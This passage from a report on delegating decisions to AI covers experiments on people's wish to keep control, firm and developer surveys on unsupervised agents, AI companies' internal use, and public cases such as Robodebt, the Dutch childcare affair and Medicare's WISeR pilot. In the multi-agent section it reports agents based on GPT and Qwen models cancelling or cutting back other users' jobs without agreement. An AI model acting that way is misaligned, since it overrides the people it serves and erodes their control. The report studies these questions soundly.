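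These early experiments used simple AI models. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a kitchen game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for every dish they delivered. They tried three versions of the same AI: one whose behaviour they could set, one with fixed settings, and one with settings they couldn't see. In every kitchen layout, the statistical model predicted that most choices would go to the partner they could control, even after adjusting for their scores with each version. Participants were willing to work with AI but wanted to control how it behaved, and they judged the controllable partner more predictable and more effective.

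Experience may also affect people differently now than it did in 2015. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, perhaps because they had seen it do well. But people who like AI are also more likely to have tried it, so researchers would have to randomly assign who uses AI to learn whether experience changes minds.

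### Playing through an agent

Delegation can change a group's result even if the delegates are no cleverer than the people they replace. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used the game behind one of the evolutionary models of delegation. They put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it.

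A player who pays her fair share of 20 units keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If she pays nothing and the group fails, she has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The players therefore have good reason to reach the target, but each would like the others to pay for it.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded. Success was more common when programs played for them: 13 of 15 groups succeeded when players had to pick one of five simple programs, such as one that always paid in 2 units, and 7 of 8 succeeded when players set up their own. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that people who play for themselves may feel betrayed when someone else pays nothing, and stop paying too.

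Most participants still wanted to play for themselves next time, though those who had set up the agent themselves were more willing to delegate again. The question was hypothetical and choosing to play cost nothing, so the answers don't show how much participants would have given up to do so. Some may have misjudged the agents. In another part of the experiment, where three people and three agents played together, 80% of the people in groups that failed thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

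A later experiment gives people better grounds for wanting to play the game themselves. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested 115 groups of four, whose members had a 50% risk of losing everything if their group missed a target of 80 units. At that risk, a player whose group contributes nothing has an even chance of keeping 40 units. That averages 20 units, the same amount she keeps if she contributes her fair share and the group succeeds.

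When players could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with only about half of those that delegated. People could see how close their group was to the target and adjust, while agents often overshot or fell short. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, delegation did not clearly affect whether groups reached the target. In both versions, contributions were more unequal in groups that delegated.

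Delegation helped people recover from failure. Terrucha and colleagues had the groups play an unannounced second game, for which delegators could reprogram their agents. After a failed first game, those who delegated raised their contributions, whereas groups that played for themselves tended to contribute less than groups that had succeeded. Wanting to keep control is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because whether it leaves a person worse off depends on how much the task rewards adjustment.

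### Advice against autonomous action

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people decide at every turn whether to use a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants bargained in groups of three over coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each participant played three games, with a different assistant available in each. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move the player had planned, and the Delegate made the move without asking.

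When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. But only access to the Delegate seemed to make groups better off. In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured 54% of the largest possible gain from trade. Groups with the Delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, while the Advisor and the Coach made little difference. If the Delegate had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

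Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a human filter. When players had the Advisor, trades they proposed with its help created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades they thought up alone. But players often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious, even-handed swaps.

Time pressure may have made this worse. The model took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to consider its advice, whereas the Delegate could simply act. With more time, players might have rejected only the bad suggestions. They were short of time, like the two examiners with 500 files a day.

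The 44% who preferred the Advisor were not necessarily willing to give up earnings for control. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI outperformed people at this game, so many may not have known that they were giving anything up. The experimenters could have measured a premium by telling players how much each kind of help was likely to earn them before they chose, as Owens and colleagues did with the quiz.

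The experiment is also an exception to the models of competition. In the two-insurer game, an insurer that delegates takes customers from one that doesn't, but in the bargaining game, players who acted for themselves gained when others delegated. Zhu and colleagues estimate that delegation raised the gains of unassisted players by 21.6%, because the agents made better offers. A player could keep control without being punished for it, and the group's problem, if it had one, was that too few people delegated.

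### One agent each or one for everyone

People who want to keep some control over a shared task might each prefer their own agent, but those agents then have to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve all the users. The users were simulated. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message each other. For the computing budget and code tasks, they show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic task, they show how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

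| Task | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth task, agents had to arrange something together, such as a food order, and one user had a request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

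Paliskara and colleagues also found that as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Users as a group usually got better results in runs with this interference, even though some of them lost work they had asked for.

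These results suggest that control could become more concentrated without anyone wanting it to. If ten colleagues each have an agent and the agents keep interfering with one another, their employer has a reason to replace the ten agents with a single coordinating agent. The colleagues may get more done, but that agent, or whoever writes its instructions, decides whose request takes priority when requests conflict.

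Separate agents can work well if someone sets common rules for them. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. When agents were required to read their messages before placing an order, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed in the fourth task succeeded. However, users who share no employer or platform may find it hard to agree on common rules.

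### Autonomous weapons if others have them

Polls find that majorities favor human control of lethal force, but the questions seldom include information about what enemies are doing. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, randomly varied this information in survey experiments with Americans. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops.

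A respondent who opposes autonomous weapons unless an enemy builds them has the same kind of preference as the insurers' members in the coordination game, who wanted to keep human control only if the rival did. She could support a treaty against them and later support a programme to build them, simply because she came to believe that an enemy was building them. A government that goes ahead with such weapons may therefore be following public opinion, even if most people oppose them in a poll that doesn't mention rivals.

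In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended strongly on whether people believed these weapons would make more errors than human-controlled ones. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. These findings support the idea that opposition is conditional, but the study isn't a replication of Horowitz's result about rivals.

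In both experiments, people reacted to a few sentences about an imaginary situation. In a real crisis, they would also hear politicians, generals and campaigners disagree about how accurate the weapons were and what the enemy had.

### What people would pay for everyone to stop

People who use a product only because others do may not be better off with it, although economists usually conclude that people benefit from a product if they pay for it or keep using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) devised a way to test whether users are better off with a product, and applied it to college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

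The researchers first asked how much a student would have to be paid to give up her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked what it would be worth to her if everyone, including her, gave up their accounts, supposing that the researchers would get the other students at her university to do so. The researchers told students that their choices could actually determine what happened.

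On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed, but the average user would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The first two amounts would usually be taken to mean that the platforms made students better off. But many students were using a product they wished didn't exist, because being the only one without it was worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

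The method would be just as useful for studying delegation to AI, because it can distinguish between two cases in which the observed choices are the same. In the two-insurer game, both insurers delegate if members value human control at $3 million and AI adds nothing to joint profits. They also delegate if AI adds $7 million to each insurer's profit, but then the members are better off. The table shows what each insurer and its members would get, in millions of dollars a year, if one or both insurers went back to human examiners.

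| | AI adds nothing | AI adds $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Both insurers delegate** | 10 | 17 |
| **Only this insurer goes back** | 8 | 8 |
| **Both go back** | 13 | 13 |

In the first case, members would want to be paid $2 million to go back alone, but would pay up to $3 million for both insurers to go back. In the second, they would want $9 million to go back alone and $4 million if both did. Their answers about going back together would show that only the first case was a trap.

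An experiment with employees would be simpler to run. Researchers could ask programmers how much money they would want to stop using AI for four weeks while their colleagues kept using it, and then how much they would want, or would pay, for the whole firm to stop. Some might want $2,000 to stop alone because they would fall behind, but pay $200 for everyone to stop. Others might want $2,000 either way because AI saves them hours of dull work. Polls about pressure to use AI don't measure how many people belong to each group.

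The second question is harder to answer than the first. Few people have seen a whole university leave TikTok, so they have to guess what it would be like. They may also doubt that researchers could make this happen, and answer in a way that expresses disapproval of the product instead of a price. A firm that actually suspended AI in some of its offices could check employees' guesses by asking them again afterwards.

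### From participants to institutions

In most of these experiments, the person who kept a decision also bore the cost of keeping it. By contrast, a manager at the insurer who replaces examiners with AI keeps her own discretion while they lose theirs. Even if every examiner had a premium of 15%, the laboratory results would show only what an examiner might offer to keep deciding, not whether the manager would accept.

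Managers also place a premium on control. Owens and colleagues suggest that this could lead an executive to micromanage subordinates who know more than she does. It could also make her slow to hand her own decisions to AI, perhaps slower than a quiz-taker would be, because shareholders bear most of the lost profit. A taste for control could therefore keep decisions at the top of a firm in human hands while doing little to protect those further down.

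Institutions also often decide in committees, and a group may value keeping control more or less than its members do on average. In experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly often put no measurable value on keeping the right to decide, while teams with internal conflict valued it very highly. A harmonious board might therefore delegate more readily than any of its members would alone.

Another difference is that the bargaining experiment lasted under an hour, too short for anyone to lose skills, go out of business or hire different people. Han and colleagues list as an open question how short experiments relate to long-run change in mixed populations of people and AI. The participants' choices cannot show whether a firm that acted on the same preferences would survive years of competition with firms that delegated.

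An insurer with forty offices could run an experiment by installing the same AI in all of them and letting examiners in twenty, chosen at random, adjust its recommendations slightly. If the forecasting results carry over, examiners in those twenty offices should complain less and resign less often. The insurer could then compare how long examiners in both groups spend on each file and how many wrongful refusals they catch, to see whether the small adjustment gives them any control or only makes the system easier to accept.

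## Delegation observed in firms

A firm's written rules are a poor guide to how much it delegates to AI. Other evidence comes from AI companies' records of what business customers ask their systems to do, and from surveys of what managers and programmers let AI do unsupervised. The usage records suggest that businesses routinely hand over whole tasks, while most programmers say they closely monitor AI agents.

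### What businesses ask Claude to do

Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) is one such record, and its latest edition appeared in June. Software labels a sample of conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, by how the person and the AI divide the work. In a "directive" conversation, the person hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the person also asks for changes afterwards. Both count as automation. A conversation counts as augmentation if the person works through the task with Claude, has it check their own work or asks it to teach them something.

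In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of businesses' use of its API, which lets a company build Claude into its own software, was automation. In the Claude.ai chat app, the share was about half. Some of this gap comes from the API itself, since no one is there to discuss the work when a program sends Claude 1,000 claim files overnight.

The gap may since have narrowed. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that API use was still far more likely to be directive, but that automation had "decreased sharply" there between November and February. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that augmentation in the chat app rose from 52% to 53%, and attributed the fall in API automation to how the Index classifies workflows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had also come to supply a large share of API traffic, and it splits each job into small requests that the Index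 counts separately. Measured automation could therefore have fallen without any business returning a task to people. Over the same three months, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API use: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring markets and proposing investments.

The June edition compares products instead of businesses and individuals. It rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference is because people leave more to Claude when they do the same tasks in Claude Code. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference is still 0.26 points when all three products run on Anthropic's Sonnet models. People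 thus seem to delegate more when a product makes delegating easy, even without a more capable AI or pressure from competitors.

Experience doesn't necessarily lead people to delegate more. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months handed over whole tasks less often than newer users, and their conversations succeeded about 10% more often. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users would automate more. The longer-term users may differ from newer ones because those who were disappointed have left.

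A more basic limitation is that these records show when a firm hands over a task, but not whether it also hands over the decision. Suppose the imaginary insurer sends every file to Claude through the API and receives a recommendation. Anthropic's log looks the same whether an examiner then spends ten minutes on the file, spends thirty seconds on it, or never sees it. The autonomy scale also doesn't measure stakes. Claude makes far more choices when it designs a website than when it answers yes or no to a request for surgery, even though the surgery decision has higher stakes. The Index also covers only one vendor, and its API data include only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic.

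### Permission to act alone

Surveys can measure whether a person has to approve what the AI does, which usage records don't show. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. One question was whether AI agents may change a firm's live software without a person's approval if the change passes automated tests. The first three rows below cover only respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents.

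| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unapproved changes, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's tools for testing agents | 31% | 59% |

The 56% in August is made up of the 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% who were building systems that would allow them within a year.

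A fall of 19 points in one month would be a surprisingly fast change of policy. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents, so even in a random sample chance could move the 56% by nine points either way. The larger share of August respondents with the final say on buying AI can't explain the fall, because those people were keener than average on unapproved changes in both months. A bigger problem is that VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of self-selected readers and panel members each month. The share using OpenAI's testing tools nearly doubled in the same month, which is faster than companies usually adopt software, so the August respondents probably worked at rather different firms.

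The surveys are better evidence that many firms have a reason to be careful. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before releasing it, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about expensive mistakes, since a company bears much of the cost when its own website breaks.

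Programmers describe even closer supervision. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). The share who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, but 63% said they rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human intervention. Sixty per cent said agents could not make system changes without approval.

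The survey respondents were individuals, however, and a careful programmer may work for a company that takes less care. "Intervention" could also mean anything from rewriting the code to glancing at it. And 82% worried about the accuracy of what agents told them, a concern that should fade if agents become more accurate. The survey shows that people supervised agents in early 2026, but not that they would continue to.

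In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, more than half said that their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Across five types of AI, the share ranged from 54% for tools that write text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

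Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each survey counts. A chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens acts within set rules without review. So does robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and that companies used long before today's agents. VentureBeat, by contrast, asked about changes that could take a firm's website offline. A company could truthfully tell Vanson Bourne that its AI acts alone and tell VentureBeat that a person approves every change.

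The managers were also reporting what they believed, and 45% thought their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, while 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. If they are right, a good deal of delegation happens where company rules still require human judgement. The survey has a commercial connection, since the chief executive who comments on it runs Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services.

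### From doing to supervising

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that interviewed people at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. Most were large, established firms in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. The companies gave AI particular tasks, not whole jobs, and employees moved from doing those tasks to supervising the AI's work. At the hospital group Mass General Brigham, for example, AI drafted replies to patients' messages, and doctors and nurses edited the drafts.

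One insurer, which the study calls Epsilon, sends agents to judge how risky a property is to insure. They used to search long manuals for the relevant standards. Epsilon planned for AI to find and summarise the passages and for the agent to review the result. The agent would still make the assessment, but the software would choose most of what she read beforehand. Park argues that an AI can gain real authority this way while people keep signing the decisions. An agent who knows the manuals well might notice a missing passage, but a new agent might not.

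Another firm, a technology company that the study calls Zeta, was more cautious. It used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because it couldn't predict exactly what the model would write. Older software sent a prepared reply to each type of question, so that customers who asked the same thing got the same answer. The model's sorting still determined which reply a customer got, and a complaint put in the wrong category would get the wrong one, but Zeta had decided in advance everything that the system could say.

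Supervising AI can be skilled work or a formality. Armstrong and Shah compare it with the work of airline pilots and nuclear plant operators, who are well paid and have to understand the whole system. They also compare it with minding factory machines, which often pays less and is harder to recruit for. Reviewing AI output can be as tedious as minding machines, but it can also require more expertise than a beginner has. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, AI helped draft the paperwork for approval of new medicines, and only someone who already knew what good paperwork looked like could check it.

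Firms therefore need experienced reviewers, but some are hiring fewer of the beginners who could become experienced. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Armstrong and Shah also found slower hiring of junior programmers, but couldn't tell whether companies were responding to what AI already did or to what they expected it to do. If expectations are the reason, this is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, which can happen without layoffs.

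The MIT study gives only an early view of AI agents because the companies began to discuss them near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah saw agents as an incremental step from robotic process automation, and expected people to remain important wherever the stakes were high. But one of their examples, an agent that automatically quotes a price for insuring someone, would make a decision that matters to the customer. Agents have improved a lot since the interviews. The researchers also spoke mostly to managers, who may have a better opinion of the new supervisory jobs than the people doing them have.

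### Rivals, savings, fashion and orders

The models of competition predict that firms delegate because they expect to lose business to rivals that do. Some of the MIT interviews support this. Many of the companies had led their industries for decades, and they acted quickly because they feared that newcomers with AI would overtake them. Expecting such a loss is enough to create competitive pressure, even if the newcomers never arrive. But the firms' early behaviour also fits other explanations.

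In April 2023, executives at a Fortune 500 insurer that the study calls Lambda ordered an internal AI platform and wanted it ready by 1 May. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial. Lambda's data scientists didn't know how their colleagues could best use it, so they left the employees to find out. An order like this may reflect fear of rivals, but even without rivals, executives might have given the same order after hearing that AI was having its "iPhone moment", as a manager at a large insurer put it.

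Cost-cutting doesn't explain the first year well. Companies often judged their working AI tools by how many employees used them. Finance chiefs demanded evidence of a return only later, whereas a firm that had adopted AI to save money would presumably have measured the savings from the start. Some companies bought AI so that employees, who would use it anyway, would use it safely. Others got AI features in software they already had, such as the sales system Salesforce, without the company or its workers choosing to adopt them.

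In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of managers agreed that AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. The statement itself gave competition as the reason, so their agreement shows little about how important competition is compared with other pressures. When the managers chose their highest priorities, 45% included strong governance, access controls and responsible use, and only 26% included deploying AI as fast as possible.

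*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) comes closer to testing how rivals matter, because it observes competing businesses and not only their managers' opinions. It examines petrol stations in Germany, where software that sets petrol prices became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to its neighbours. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

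Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose substantially if both adopted the software but did not rise if only one did. The researchers take this as a sign that the software weakened competition between the stations.

This game differs from the one between the two insurers, in which an insurer gained $4 million by delegating alone. Suppose each of two petrol stations earns 10 if neither or only one uses the software, and 12 if both do. Neither owner can take profit from the other by delegating first, and neither regrets delegating once both have done so. The owners would not want a pact to bring back human pricing, but drivers might well want a law against the software because they pay for the owners' gain. The case resembles Fershtman and Judd's price-setting firms.

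The result is better evidence of the effects of delegation than of why station owners chose it. A lone adopter might have sold more petrol or saved a manager's time, neither of which would show up in its margin. Some stations without a local competitor also seem to have adopted the software. A brand's decision helped predict whether its stations adopted it, which suggests orders from headquarters.

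The same market could show whether stations adopt pricing software because their rivals do. When a brand's headquarters buys the software, its stations adopt it in many towns at about the same time, for reasons that have little to do with any one town. Researchers could check whether other brands' stations in those towns then adopt sooner than similar stations elsewhere. If they don't, pressure from neighbours can't be the main reason for delegating. A similar study of insurers would follow firms whose largest rival switched to AI because its foreign parent company decided to.

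### Inside the AI companies

If any firms are about to hand over most of their decisions to AI, AI companies should be among the first, because they have the newest models, employees who know how to use them, and close competitors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

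How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed three tasks in a row with no human intervention, about half of such projects would succeed at the 79% rate, and fewer than one in sixty at the 25% rate. A company can therefore leave an agent to monitor a training run and still need a programmer for the systems that run the finished model.

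These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent had a chance of completing them. They would probably be lower for all the work that researchers do. Even an agent that runs an experiment perfectly may have had no part in deciding that it was worth running.

The volume of AI work at Anthropic puts pressure on human control. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly rely on software to select which of the agents' work to look at.

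In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* falls as output grows. If an employee's agents produce 20 hours of reading a week and she has five hours for it, she reads a quarter. If the output doubles, she reads an eighth, even though her authority and job description are the same. She may still keep real control if she can tell which parts matter and reads those.

Waiting for people also slows the agents down. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occur because an agent is waiting for human input. These delays are a sign that people still have a say, but the company could avoid them by no longer requiring an answer, and it would have an incentive to do so even without competitors.

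Competition may add to the pressure to delegate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down in the same week that the company described how AI was speeding up its research. A company could hold both positions if it were willing to slow down only when the others did, like an insurer in the coordination game.

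Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. That seems likely for programming at other companies, but it is less clear for work in which mistakes take longer to appear. A programmer can often test an agent's code within minutes, whereas an insurer may learn only after an appeal, if at all, that it wrongly refused to cover an operation.

### Decisions at the top

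The work that ordinary companies have demonstrably delegated to AI is mostly drafting, sorting, searching and answering routine questions. People have generally continued to handle difficult cases, approve risky changes and choose where to use AI. At Lambda, for example, employees and managers proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023, and about thirty went into operation after a review that included a "responsible AI committee". Senior leaders decided which of other people's tasks to delegate, and the MIT interviews contain little about whether they delegated their own.

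Senior people do use AI. In Stack Overflow's survey, half of senior executives used agents every day, though the survey is aimed at programmers, so these executives may not be typical. In Anthropic's June survey, which it linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other things. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, also said that AI lacks judgement and management ability, although managers have a stake in believing this.

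Even a low share of sessions could include important decisions. Anthropic's March edition found that management tasks had grown from 3% to 5% of chat use in three months, partly because of analytical work such as preparing investment memos. If a director asks for a memo on whether to buy a competitor, the usage record would show one document whether she reads it closely and argues with her colleagues about it or adopts its recommendation after a quick look. Only in the second case has she delegated the decision by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's test.

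None of these surveys or usage records counts how many acquisitions, closures or large investments AI has decided, an indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose. A company could start its own count by recording what the AI recommended before each board meeting, what the directors concluded before seeing the recommendation, and what they decided afterwards. If directors regularly changed their minds to agree with the AI and could not explain why, the board would have lost real authority, even though it still voted on every item.

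## Delegation observed in government agencies

Government agencies have automated decisions about benefits, taxes and medical care, in some cases long before today's AI. The game between the two insurers doesn't explain this, because a benefits office, for example, can't lose its claimants to a competitor.

Backlogs are one reason agencies delegate decisions. If an office receives 100,000 claims a year and its staff can decide 90,000, 30,000 people are waiting after three years. The office can hire more staff, spend less time on each claim, or automate. A claimant who has waited four months may well prefer automation. Norway automatically grants child benefit to most parents once a birth is on record, so they don't have to apply.

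The pressure from budget cuts is more like competition. A finance ministry may deduct the savings it expects from new software from an agency's budget before the software works. An agency that keeps its decisions with people then runs out of money, although no other agency gains. Ministers may also order automation because they have promised to reduce fraud. Parties compete for votes, so there is some competitive pressure at the political level.

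Suppliers have an interest too, and sometimes a sympathetic official. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* suggests that Abe Sutton may have influenced the design of WISeR, a US health programme. Sutton is the head of the centre responsible for WISeR and had been involved in two health start-ups, but his career doesn't show why he chose the design.

A government agency that delegates against citizens' wishes has no rival, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and its government can end the delegation without anyone else's agreement. Reversal should therefore be easier than for the two insurers. But mistakes also hurt the agency less, because its claimants can't go elsewhere. Competition won't remove a bad system, so someone with the power to order a correction has to notice the errors.

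The agency problem also arises in government, where the chain of delegation is longer than in a firm. Citizens elect legislators, who oversee ministers, who instruct officials, who hire a supplier. If legislators, ministers, officials and the supplier each give citizens' wish for human control 80% of the weight that the group before them gave it, the supplier gives it about 41% of the weight that citizens did.

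### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and the payment falls as a person's earnings for that fortnight rise. The tax office, however, holds annual earnings figures from employers. Staff at Centrelink, the benefits agency, used to compare the fortnightly and annual figures for selected people and ask for payslips if they didn't match. They carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

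In July 2015 the government began piloting an automated version, which Australians later nicknamed Robodebt. At its height the program sent about 20,000 letters a week. If a recipient didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the program spread the income reported by their employer evenly over the fortnights that income covered and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The program would divide her annual income of $13,000 by 26 and count $500 as earned in every fortnight, including those for which she had reported no earnings. Centrelink would then demand repayment of money she didn't owe. The program used simple arithmetic, with no learning from data or anything like judgement.

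Many people could have objected, and several did. In December 2014 government lawyers advised that using averages in this way didn't comply with the law, but the proposal to ministers stated that no new legislation was needed. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, warned senior officials in early 2017. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have risked a binding public judgement. It didn't appeal, and it kept sending letters to everyone else. Recipients could appeal too, but many didn't know how the program had calculated their debt, and some just paid.

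Victoria Legal Aid challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. Centrelink reduced the first client's debt to zero before the judge could rule, so the lawyers brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt had no legal basis. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The government returned the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. A royal commission set out what officials knew in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

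### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch tax officials made the decisions on childcare benefit themselves, but a statistical model helped select which claims they examined. Parents receive the benefit in advance and settle the account afterwards. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, ministers promised a crackdown, and the tax authority introduced a model trained on earlier applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For some years, one of the inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials saw the score but no explanation of what had raised it.

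Much of the damage came from a rule that people had made. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A missing payment of a few hundred euros could produce a debt of tens of thousands. A separate team stopped payments to every client of any childcare agency it suspected of fraud. Picking files at random would have spread the harm more evenly but would not have ended it.

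Parents who appealed usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the strict reading of the law. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had treated a group of families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors disregarded the memo. In August the national ombudsman also recommended compensating these families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years getting the government to release documents.

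The Council of State abandoned the strict reading in October 2019, about six years after the crackdown began. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. Families had gone through divorces, evictions and job losses that money could not undo. The state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and compensating tens of thousands of families will cost it several billion euros.

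### AI reviewers in Medicare

Unlike these two systems, today's AI can read documents. Since January 2026, companies working for Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, have been using it to do roughly the work of the imaginary insurer's examiners. In the WISeR pilot, doctors in six states need approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, to be sure that Medicare will pay for any of more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. One company in each state reviews the requests.

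Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation before the pilot. KFF Health News cites a poll from the July before the launch in which nearly three-quarters of respondents called prior authorisation a major problem. Their objection is to the requirement itself, regardless of who decides. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials say the pilot will reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call it "horrendous".

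The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Software may approve requests alone, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible. Requiring review only for refusals guards against wrongful refusals, which are harder to correct than wrongful approvals. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

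A formal appeal is harder. According to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the doctor or patient can appeal only if the company refuses a request, the doctor goes ahead anyway, and the contractor that pays Medicare's bills then denies the claim. A patient who goes without the treatment because she can't risk the bill has no claim to appeal.

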